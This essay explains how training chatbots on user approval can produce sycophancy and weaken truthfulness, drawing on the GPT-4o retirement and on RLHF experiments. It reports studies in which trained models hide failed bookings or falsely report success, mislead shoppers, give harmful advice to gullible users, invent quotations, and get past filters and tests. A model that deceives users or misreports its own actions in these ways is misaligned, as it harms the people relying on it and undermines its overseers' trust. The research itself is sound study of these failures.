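OpenAI first tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, when it released GPT-5 and described the new model as "less effusively agreeable". Many users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. One user told Altman in a Reddit discussion that people's strong bonds with the old model should count as "a measure of success". Such bonds would also improve a company's retention figures.

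On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT two weeks later (OpenAI, 2026). It said that newer models offered more warmth and more control over tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure is a poor measure of how many people would have preferred the model, because by then only paying users had access and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. The Journal estimated that 0.1% could still amount to hundreds of thousands of people. Its sources said that, in internal meetings, OpenAI officials had also cited the difficulty of containing the model's potential for harm as a reason for retiring it.

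OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that more than 20,000 people had by then signed petitions against the decision and that some were building their own versions. Some users credited GPT-4o with keeping them alive. A California judge had also consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and other harm involving ChatGPT users. Both the loyalty and the complaints seem to come from the model's tendency to mirror and encourage people, so its popularity is a poor guide to whether it was good for them.

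In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention (Tech Times, *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe*, 2026). Those records might show how much weight the thumbs reward had. On 14 October, eight states sued the company. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI worked to manipulate users, raise engagement and build dependency. These are allegations, and OpenAI's own account of April 2025 describes a mistake.

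GPT-4o's supporters are still campaigning. That same month, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), reported on a proposal that OpenAI release the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that others could run it. Software developers could still use some versions through OpenAI's API, which connects their programs to its models. According to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), that access will also end on 14 January 2027.

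## Why can rewarding approval weaken the link to facts?

OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 partly to a new reward for thumbs-up ratings from users. Rewarding approval can also make answers less accurate, even though most people prefer true answers. The usual explanation is that raters approve of answers that seem true to them, and often lack the facts that would show that an answer is false.

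### What a rater can check

In the phone shop example, the shopper who rates the reply never sees the product sheet, so on average she will rate a "yes" about a 4G phone the same as a "yes" about a 5G phone. If she prefers "yes" to "no", the chatbot gets the best ratings by saying "yes" whatever the sheet lists, and its answers then don't depend on the evidence.

In practice, some raters check the facts. Suppose raters who don't check score "yes" 0.75 and "no" 0.5, while those who look up the phone score a correct answer 1 and a wrong one 0. If a share c of raters check, then for a 4G phone, where "no" is correct, "yes" averages 0.75(1 − c) and "no" averages 0.5(1 − c) + c. These are equal when c is 0.2, so the correct answer scores higher only if more than one rater in five checks. The share needed rises as the false answer becomes more appealing to raters who don't check.

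*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) proves a general version of this. In the paper's model, the rater sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and rates accordingly. Even with unlimited ratings, standard RLHF then trains the system to produce outcomes that look good to the rater. For example, an assistant installing software can hide its error messages. If the rater takes a log without errors as a sign of success, training rewards hiding them. The paper proves that when such training leads to worse behaviour than was possible, the system makes raters overestimate its results, sacrifices real value to make a good impression, or does both.

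An exception is a rater who knows exactly how the system behaves and reasons perfectly, because their ratings would be right on average. For example, a shopper who knew that the chatbot always says "yes" would learn nothing from a "yes" and would rate it accordingly. Lang and colleagues consider such a rater unrealistic, though regular users may learn to discount some of what a chatbot tells them.

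Giving raters the evidence doesn't help much if they lack the time to read it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 experienced readers a passage of about 5,000 tokens, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. The readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and earned more if they were right. Even before the model had gone through RLHF, they were wrong 41% to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

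Adding raters removes errors that differ from person to person, but not errors they share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters under the same conditions may develop the same bias, which quality control based on their agreement would not remove. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often make up a preference on the spot from whatever cues they have. In two RLHF datasets, they found that raters' inconsistency leaned in particular directions. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful.

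### What raters reward

Raters who cannot check the facts have to judge a reply by other qualities. Researchers met this problem in machine translation well before chatbots. Someone who reads only the translation can tell whether it is fluent but not whether it is faithful to the original. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recalls researchers' worry that translation systems put fluency ahead of faithfulness, and says later research confirmed it.

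Confidence is one such quality. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers mark errors in chatbot replies and another group score the same replies for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. A chatbot trained on such scores would learn to attempt an answer even when it had little information. Exam-style tests that give no credit for declining to answer also encourage this.

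Hosking and colleagues then instructed the models to write either assertively or cautiously, and themselves checked a sample of the replies. The crowdworkers missed some factual errors overall, with more missed in assertive replies and fewer in cautious ones. Assertiveness was also strongly correlated with overall quality scores (0.68, where 1 is a perfect correlation). That correlation may arise because better replies also sound more confident, but the missed errors show that tone affected judgements of fact.

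Raters also tend to prefer longer replies and replies with more citations. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in about 12,000 votes by people comparing two chatbots that search the web. For about 800 conversations, software also checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning votes almost as strongly (coefficient 0.273) as supporting citations were (0.285). A reply could evidently look well researched even when its citations were irrelevant. These are correlations, so something else about the replies may have won the votes.

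Expert raters seem to behave differently. *SciArena* (2025) collected researchers' votes on answers about the scientific literature and found that the researchers preferred citations that supported the claims. Length affected their votes less than half as much as it did in Search Arena. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons, made by researchers who could access the cited sources, and found that a reply with more citations was slightly less likely to win, other things equal. The questions differed as well as the raters, but the results are what one would expect if people rely on appearances mainly when they cannot check.

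A reply can also win approval by agreeing with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then used the results to predict which reply a human rater had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6%, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

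In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers two replies to a user who held a misconception. One agreed persuasively, while the other corrected the user and explained why. The crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise.

The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 had a similar weakness. For 95% of the misconceptions, it scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction. Corrections that came with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still won 45% of the time. The bare and explained corrections were equally true, so much of the reward was for the explanation. The test was demanding because Sharma and colleagues had picked each agreeing reply from 4,096 attempts.

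More recent evidence suggests that raters' preference for agreement is weaker and less uniform than critics often assume. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how strongly replies agreed with users' claims in three sets of human ratings. The ratings in HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues used, come from crowdworkers acting as users. Those in Chatbot Arena come from real users, and those in Community Alignment come from annotators from five countries. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred reply agreed more, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

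| Ratings | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, because the user was right. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that ratings of mostly valid claims can reward agreement for good reasons and still lead a model to favour agreement in general. The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid claims is more worrying, because those voters preferred agreement when the user was wrong.

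Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply. Users who believe the misconception in their message will think a reply that agrees with it is correct. Thumbs-ups always come from the person who wrote the message. The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid claims fits the conjecture, but the three sets of ratings differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

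### How training amplifies a preference for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also work out when training turns raters' preferences into sycophancy. They consider messages x in which a user states or implies a false belief. For each reply y, A(x, y) is 1 if the reply endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. A policy π gives the probability of each reply to each message, so it describes how a chatbot behaves. Its sycophancy is its average rate of agreement with false beliefs:

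S(π) = E_x [ E_y [ A(x, y) ] ]

Here E is the average over the messages x and the policy's replies y. A chatbot that endorses the false belief 30% of the time has a sycophancy of 0.3.

Training starts from a base policy π₀ and looks for the policy that maximises

E_y [ r(x, y) ] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average score r from the reward model. The KL term measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one, and is zero if they are the same. A larger β makes training push harder for reward, because it reduces the penalty for moving away from the old policy.

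This problem has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · w / E₀[w], where w = e^(β · r(x, y))

E₀ is an average over the base policy's replies. Training multiplies the old probability of each reply by a weight w that grows with its score, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The new rate of agreement for a message is therefore E₀[A · w] / E₀[w]. Subtracting the old rate, E₀[A], gives

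change in agreement = (E₀[A · w] − E₀[A] · E₀[w]) / E₀[w] = Cov₀(A, w) / E₀[w]

The covariance, Cov₀(A, w), is positive if agreeing replies have higher weights on average than other replies, and negative if they have lower weights. The denominator is always positive, so the sign of the covariance determines whether agreement increases or decreases. Averaging this change over all the messages gives the overall change in sycophancy.

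Training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. If high-scoring replies agree with the user more often than low-scoring ones, agreement rises too, even if nobody meant to reward it. If corrections score higher, the same training makes the chatbot less sycophantic. When training changes the chatbot only slightly, comparing the average scores of agreeing and correcting replies is enough to predict which kind will become more common.

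For example, suppose a chatbot agrees with a false belief 30% of the time before training, every agreeing reply scores 0.5 higher than every correction, and β is 4. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(4 × 0.5), or about 7.4. The odds rise from 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, to 3.17, so the chatbot now agrees about 76% of the time. If agreeing replies had scored 0.5 lower instead, agreement would have fallen to about 5%.

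Under the Bradley-Terry model, a score difference of 0.5 means that raters choose the agreeing reply 62% of the time. So a fairly mild preference among raters can produce a chatbot that agrees with the false belief in three conversations out of four.

The theorem also applies to properties of replies other than agreement, so it shows how replies can become less closely tied to evidence. Suppose the phone shop's chatbot initially says "yes" for 90% of 5G phones and 10% of 4G phones. Raters cannot see the product sheet, and "yes" scores 0.5 higher than "no" for both kinds of phone. Training then multiplies the odds of "yes" by the same factor for both.

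| β | Says "yes" about a 5G phone | Says "yes" about a 4G phone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| 4 | 98.5% | 45.1% | 53 points |
| 8 | 99.8% | 85.8% | 14 points |

The last column measures how much the answer depends on the product sheet. This dependence shrinks even though the raters never rewarded the chatbot for ignoring the sheet, only for saying "yes".

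Shapira and colleagues observe that amplification nearly vanishes if the base policy is confident in its knowledge whatever the user believes, because there are then few agreeing replies to promote. This protection weakens as β rises. With the same score difference, a chatbot that starts at 1% agreement reaches 7% when β is 4 and 36% when β is 8.

More training can reduce sycophancy, because a reply's weight grows exponentially with its score and a few excellent replies can dominate. Suppose all agreeing replies score 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10% score 3. Agreeing replies have the higher average, so gentle training (β = 0.5) raises agreement from 30% to 34%. At β = 2, the few excellent corrections carry so much weight that agreement falls to 7%. In this respect the theory fits what Sharma and colleagues found with Claude 2's reward model, where stronger optimisation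 increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions to which the user had added a wrong guess or a challenge. For example, one user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies when told to agree with the user and 64 when told to correct them, and three public reward models scored the replies. Agreeing replies had the higher average score for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, so corrections usually scored higher.

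Shapira and colleagues then had a chatbot draft several replies to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest, much as Chai did. Choosing from more drafts made the selected replies more sycophantic when the reward model favoured agreement and less sycophantic when it favoured correction. This supports the prediction about whether sycophancy rises or falls, but the reward models were small by commercial standards, and the instructions to agree may also have produced a warmer style that itself scored well. The formula also assumes unlimited ratings and perfect optimisation, which no company has. They also propose a penalty on agreement to cancel the effect.

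### Why coherence survives

Raters can penalise incoherence even when they cannot check facts. A rater who knows nothing about a phone can still notice that a reply first lists 5G support and then gives 4G as the fastest network, because both statements are on the screen. The rater can also notice if the chatbot contradicts what it wrote two messages earlier. Training will therefore tend to preserve coherence while answers become less grounded in evidence.

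Rewarding approval can make errors worse when raters look only for contradictions. Suppose a reply wrongly says that a 4G phone supports 5G. If the reply later mentions the phone's 4G limit, it contradicts itself, but a false claim about fast downloads would be consistent with the first error. These raters will therefore prefer a reply that is wrong throughout to one that is partly right.

There is less evidence for this step than for the others. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, an assertive tone made crowdworkers miss more factual errors but had no significant effect on how many contradictions they reported. One would expect this if contradictions are easier to see than factual errors. But the crowdworkers were also more likely to report that a reply contradicted itself when it belonged to a different question, even though whether a reply contradicts itself doesn't depend on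 the question.

Hou and colleagues found that, in a set of 169 comparisons, PhD-level annotators were less likely to prefer replies whose numbered citations didn't match their own reference lists. Wen and colleagues found that, after RLHF, their model sometimes defended wrong answers with "consistent but untruthful arguments". A direct test would plant contradictions and false claims in the same replies and count how many of each raters catch, but none of these experiments did that.

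Coherence also gives some protection against error when raters know part of the subject. A shopper who remembers that a phone came out in 2015 may realise that a claim that it has 5G doesn't fit that date, because 5G networks arrived later. To satisfy her, the answer has to be consistent with at least one fact. This protection is weakest when the rater knows nothing about the subject, and people often ask chatbots about such subjects.

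### Ratings come before consequences

Even a careful rater with all the documents can't observe an answer's later effects when rating it. Suppose someone asks whether they can stop their knee exercises now that the pain has gone. They may give a thumbs-up to a reply that they have earned a rest, but not to advice to continue for six more weeks. If the pain returns in three months, they might reverse both ratings, but by then the developer has already trained the chatbot on the original ones. Shapira and colleagues interpret OpenAI's account of the April update as a case of giving too much weight to short-term preferences.

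An expert could partly solve this problem by predicting the consequences of each reply. A physiotherapist, for example, would probably give the first reply a low rating. Ordinary users are less able to make such predictions, and the unwelcome advice is about their own knee. A paid annotator has no stake in the answer but never finds out whether the knee recovered.

Some harm would not appear even in the user's later ratings. If a chatbot wrongly assures someone that a quarrel was entirely their partner's fault, the partner may suffer most of the harm but doesn't rate the reply.

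Developers could wait for later outcomes, but these are hard to trace to particular replies. A user who sends 30 messages a day gets 900 replies in a month, but whether they still use the app at the end is a single yes-or-no result for all 900.

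## What do training experiments show about truthfulness?

If raters approve of false answers that they cannot check, training a chatbot on their approval should make its claims depend less on the facts. Researchers can test this by training a model themselves, which lets them control both the facts in its input and the reward. They can ask the model the same questions before and after training and compare how often its claims match the facts. Several teams have done this since 2024, mostly with small models. Some paid people to judge the results, while others simulated users with language models told to react as a customer or reader would.

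### A shop assistant trained for satisfaction

*Machine Bullshit* reports an experiment that closely resembles the phone shop example. In a simulated online shop, an assistant helps a customer choose between three products. The customer wants a particular feature, such as 5G support in a phone, but sees only the prices, while the assistant also has a list of features. The researchers made three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios, in which the cheapest product had the feature, lacked it or had no entry for it. They varied the cheapest product because customers would be happiest to find the feature there, which gives the assistant the strongest incentive to answer with a false "yes".

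The table shows how often Llama-3-8b, an open Meta model with 8 billion parameters, claimed that the product had the feature. The RLHF rewarded the customer's immediate satisfaction.

| Assistant's information | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No entry | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

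Before training, the assistant was 76 percentage points more likely to say the product had the feature when it did than when it didn't. After training, the difference was 30 points. For the older Llama-2-7b, the difference fell from 58 points to 24.

The researchers also calculated Cramér's V, which measures how strongly two sets of categories are associated. It runs from 0, when they are unrelated, to 1, when each fact always goes with its own claim:

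V = √(χ² / (n · (k − 1)))

Here n is the number of replies and k is the number of categories, which is three for both the facts and the claims. χ² measures how far the counts differ from those expected if facts and claims were unrelated. V fell from 0.575 to 0.269, so the link between facts and claims became much weaker but did not disappear. When the list showed that the feature was missing, the trained assistant still said it was missing about a quarter of the time.

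One customer wanted a television with an OLED screen. The list gave no screen type for options A and B, and an LED screen for option C. Before training, the assistant reported this. Afterwards, it suggested that A and B "could potentially deliver" a better picture with deeper blacks, but still said that C had an LED screen. Here, training changed how the assistant handled missing information more than how it handled a stated fact. In the full results, false or unsupported claims also rose more where the list had no entry (64 points) than where the feature was absent (56 points).

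### Did the model lose the information or stop reporting it?

Training might have made the model worse at reading the product list, or it might have changed only what the model claimed. To find out, the researchers also asked the model a multiple-choice question about each feature. They treated the probability it gave to an answer as its "internal belief", and compared these beliefs with its claims to customers. The Bullshit Index is

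BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

where p is the model's belief that a statement is true, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 if the model claims that it is true and 0 if the model claims that it is false. The correlation r is

r = (m₁ − m₀) / σ · √(q(1 − q))

where m₁ and m₀ are the average beliefs behind positive and negative claims, σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of claims that are positive.

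Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 to four phones supporting 5G. If it claims 5G for only the first two, r is 0.95 and the index is 0.05. If it claims 5G for only the first and last, r is 0 and the index is 1, because the claims are uncorrelated with the beliefs. A consistent liar would claim 5G for only the last two, so r would be −0.95 and the index would again be 0.05. This fits Frankfurt's distinction between liars and bullshitters.

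RLHF raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The model claimed features much more often, even when its own multiple-choice answers gave them a low probability. The researchers concluded that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth, more than confused about it.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the "belief" is itself an output of the model, given in a format that the training had not rewarded. The model may not rely on it when it talks to a customer. Still, it shows that the model could extract the information, so a shop with this assistant could not solve the problem just by supplying a better product list.

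The index is also undefined for a chatbot that always says "yes", the clearest case of answers not based on evidence, because the correlation needs negative claims to compare with the positive ones. The researchers later applied the index to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o in scenarios where the hidden information was always unfavourable. They got 0.952 and 0.987, and took these scores as signs of substantial indifference to truth. However, a perfectly honest model would admit the problem every time in these scenarios, so its index would be undefined too. The shop experiment is better evidence because the facts varied.

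After RLHF, more than 80% of the assistant's replies got the top satisfaction rating. Misleading by selecting true statements, which the paper calls paltering, rose by 57.8%. Its estimated harm to customers nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the paper's measure of how good their purchases were. In a broader set of 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant, paltering and three other forms of bullshit rose by only 8% to 10%. People who labelled examples of these forms often disagreed with each other, so the counts of false product claims are more reliable.

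### A chatbot that hides a failed booking

A chatbot can also misreport something it has just done. A few months before OpenAI's April update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In each round, the chatbot talked to the users, and the researchers then trained it on its best-rated and worst-rated replies. They repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

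The experiments used four settings. In one, users wanted support for a harmful habit such as drug use. In another, users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time. The third involved political questions, and the fourth involved booking a trip.

In the booking setting, a user asks the chatbot to make a booking, such as a flight. The chatbot calls a booking tool, which returns an error. The user sees only the chatbot's next message. Before training, the chatbot usually mentioned the error, and users tended to give such replies a thumbs-down. Because a model's replies vary at random, some left out the error, and these got better ratings. Training made such replies more common, and within a few rounds the chatbot had learned to hide the failure.

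It sometimes did so by telling the user that the booking had succeeded, and sometimes by carrying on as if it had not tried yet and asking for more details. It also tried to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

The booking tool always failed, so this experiment cannot show whether the chatbot's replies still depended on the result. A chatbot that always reports success would look the same as one that lies only about failures. The remark about the weather suggests that some replies did depend on the result, because it would be a strange response to a successful booking. If so, the chatbot was behaving more like Frankfurt's liar than his bullshitter. The difference hardly matters to the traveller, who discovers the failed booking at the airport, after the thumbs-up has entered the training data.

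### Targeting a small minority

Williams and colleagues first assumed that every simulated user would reward bad advice. That is unrealistic for people who want help with a drug habit, since many of them would appreciate being told the truth. The researchers therefore divided these users into "gameable" users, who gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged the habit, and users who rewarded sound advice. Each conversation began with a description of the user, which for gameable users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

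Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage the habit in those users and still gave everyone else appropriate advice. The same thing happened when the descriptions did not reveal that the users were gullible. The chatbot therefore told people different things about the same drug depending on who was asking. The change would barely affect an average over all users.

Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied, which it had not done during training. In that reasoning, the model almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning". The reasons fit the advice, but the advice came from what users had rewarded rather than from evidence. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply,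 as the researchers point out, so this is weaker evidence than the replies themselves.

### Safeguards that missed the problem

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, one of which was to mix examples of safe behaviour into the training data. In the drug-habit setting, this did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up 75% of the data.

The other was to have a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before the chatbot trained on them. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot talked users out of booking instead. A filter can recognise an outright lie more easily than a comment about the weather that discourages booking, so it removed the lies, and the chatbot was still rewarded for the subtler tactic.

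Standard tests missed much of the change. Williams and colleagues gave the trained models the sycophancy tests published by Sharma's team and a test for toxic language. Scores often stayed the same even for the most harmful models. When only 2% of users had been gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding safety examples improved scores even for models that still encouraged drug use. The harmful behaviour appeared in conversations like those in training, but the tests contained ordinary questions.

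A sycophancy test would probably have detected the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update, because it was obvious and widespread. Results from Williams and colleagues suggest that such a test would be much less useful for detecting a chatbot that misleads only some users.

### Arguments that persuade hurried readers

Simulated users may be easier or harder to fool than people. Wen and colleagues used human judges. The 35 readers had three minutes to check a model's answer against a long passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a computer program was correct. The models had 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programming task, they rewarded programs for passing two simple tests.

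RLHF raised people's approval rate for the models' output by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the output was hardly more likely to be correct. The table gives the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct.

| Task and reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

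After RLHF, a model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. Before RLHF, it might start by defending answer A and finish by defending answer B, which readers noticed. In one case after RLHF, the model made up quotations containing statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and a reader gave those statistics as the reason for agreeing.

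Serious problems in the code for the reading task weaken these results as evidence that ordinary RLHF produces coherent answers that are not based on the facts, though other researchers have often cited them that way. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported the problems in 2026 in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The reward model was given the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but never the passage. The chatbot was given only the beginning of the passage during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, this shortened version lacked the information needed to answer in 86% to 88% of cases.

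When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, their chatbots chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. Much of this bias was present before RLHF. The starting model from Wen's team chose B 88.5% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. With these changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the chatbot's passage and hid it from the reward model again, but kept the newer model and the reasoning, accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing.

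Wen's team defended its design in a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. The team said it withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long documents, and added that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. The first point has some merit, because many users rate answers without reading the sources. But the original paper did not mention either restriction and presented its set-up as standard practice. A chatbot that has not seen the relevant part of a passage also cannot learn to answer truthfully, however carefully raters check its answers.

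The replication covered only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the tests with human readers. Still, across the two studies, training on approval taught the model to argue persuasively when neither it nor the reward model had the evidence, and to answer more accurately when both had it. RLHF can therefore make answers either more or less grounded in facts. The replication changed both models' access to evidence together, so we can't tell how much depends on the chatbot's information and how much on the reward model's.

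### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty readers, who chose between two versions of each text without seeing the source. El and Zou then trained the models on the version most readers preferred. In a second method, the models also learned to predict the readers' comments.

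The most widely quoted result is that a 7.5% rise in engagement on social media came with 188.6% more disinformation. It comes from Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, trained with the second method. The 7.5% rise means that readers preferred the trained model's posts to the original model's 57.5% of the time, rather than 50%. The share of posts containing disinformation, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. If El and Zou evaluated one post for each of their 1,024 test articles, that is an increase from about 17 posts to 49. Some of these errors were small. In one example from the paper, the article reports at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model's post gives 80.

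Llama-3.1-8B had the opposite result on the same task. Its posts became more popular, but the share with disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. The contrast fits the theory that approval can make a model more or less truthful, depending on which replies people like. El and Zou do not explain why the two models differed.

Both models made false claims more often after training in sales pitches and campaign statements. In Llama's campaign statements, for instance, disinformation rose from 5.08% to 6.41%. El and Zou then repeated the experiment with readers described by age, income and other demographic facts instead of short biographies. Misrepresentation in sales pitches still increased, by 18% on average, but disinformation in campaign statements did not change overall. On social media, disinformation rose by 77.4% for Qwen with the second training method and fell by 11.9% with the first.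 The evidence that optimising for popularity reduces accuracy is therefore fairly consistent for sales but mixed for social media.

For the sales task, El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama and one from the trained version, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained version 56.2% of the time, almost the same rate as the simulated readers. This is good evidence that simulated readers can predict which pitch people will prefer. It doesn't show that people preferred the false claims, which appeared in fewer than 3% of the pitches. The models made these claims despite instructions to be truthful.

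### Training for warmth

A chatbot's accuracy can also suffer when developers change only its tone. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing the content. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, without using any ratings. Two of the models, Llama-70b and GPT-4o, were much larger than those in the other experiments.

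The warm models made more mistakes on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Error rates rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points for medicine. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. The Oxford Internet Institute's 2026 summary of the study gives the example of a user asking whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models explain that it can't, but a warm model might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response".

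To check whether any fine-tuning would have had this effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those models did about as well as the originals, and in some conditions better. The warm models scored about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. As in the shop experiment, the warm models seem to have retained most of their knowledge but used it less reliably in conversation.

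The cause of the errors is uncertain. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth when they are being kind, so a model that learns a kind style from human text may also learn to soften the truth. GPT-4o may also have weakened some corrections while rewriting the replies. The researchers checked only 50 of the 3,667 rewritten replies against the originals.

Warmth and engagement are different, but Meta's experiment with heart reactions found that users reward encouragement, so training on their reactions could make a chatbot warmer even if nobody asked for that. The chatbot might then lose accuracy in the way Ibrahim and colleagues describe, even if no user had rewarded a false statement. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that instructing a model to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect, so a different method may avoid some of the loss.

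### What small models and simulated users can establish

Experiments with simulated users can show how a certain kind of feedback changes a model during training, but not how often real people give that feedback. Williams and colleagues chose settings in which they expected harmful replies to earn good ratings. This is less of a problem because they found that a model could learn to target susceptible users even when only 2% of users were susceptible. In a product as large as ChatGPT, 2% of users would be millions of people. But a real chatbot would have to recognise those people from what they write, which is probably harder than using a description written for an experiment.

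Real users also have outside knowledge that simulated users lack. El and Zou note that people can use it to penalise invented claims, which might reduce the problem.

It is difficult to predict how the results would change with larger models. Williams and colleagues also trained Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour increased in those too. They expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective. But a more capable model can also earn approval by being right more often, as happened when Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages. The warmth study is the best evidence that training a large commercial model to have a pleasant manner can make it less accurate as a side effect, but that study did not use user feedback.

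The shop experiment compared a model trained for satisfaction with the original model, so it doesn't show how much also rewarding correct answers would have helped. A company could repeat Meta's heart-reaction experiment and also check the chatbots' claims against known facts, which would show how heavily a developer can reward approval before accuracy starts to fall.

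## How much of the problem has other causes?

Other causes probably account for a large part of the problem. The training experiments show that rewarding approval can make a model less truthful, but language models also invent facts and give in to users when nobody has trained them on engagement. The other explanations concern different stages, from the text a model first learns from to the way users check its answers, and several can be true at once.

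### Errors from predicting text

Pretraining includes no step that checks facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining would lead a model to write some false statements even if every statement in the training text were true. They compare writing true statements with the easier task of sorting statements into true and false. Any language model can do the sorting if we count a statement as true when the model gives it a high enough probability. A model that sorts badly must therefore also make errors when it writes, and as a rough rule its error rate in writing is at least twice its error rate in sorting an even mix of true and false statements.

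A model can't sort correct answers from incorrect ones when the facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, because a person's name gives no clue to the date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different well-formed dates, all wrong.

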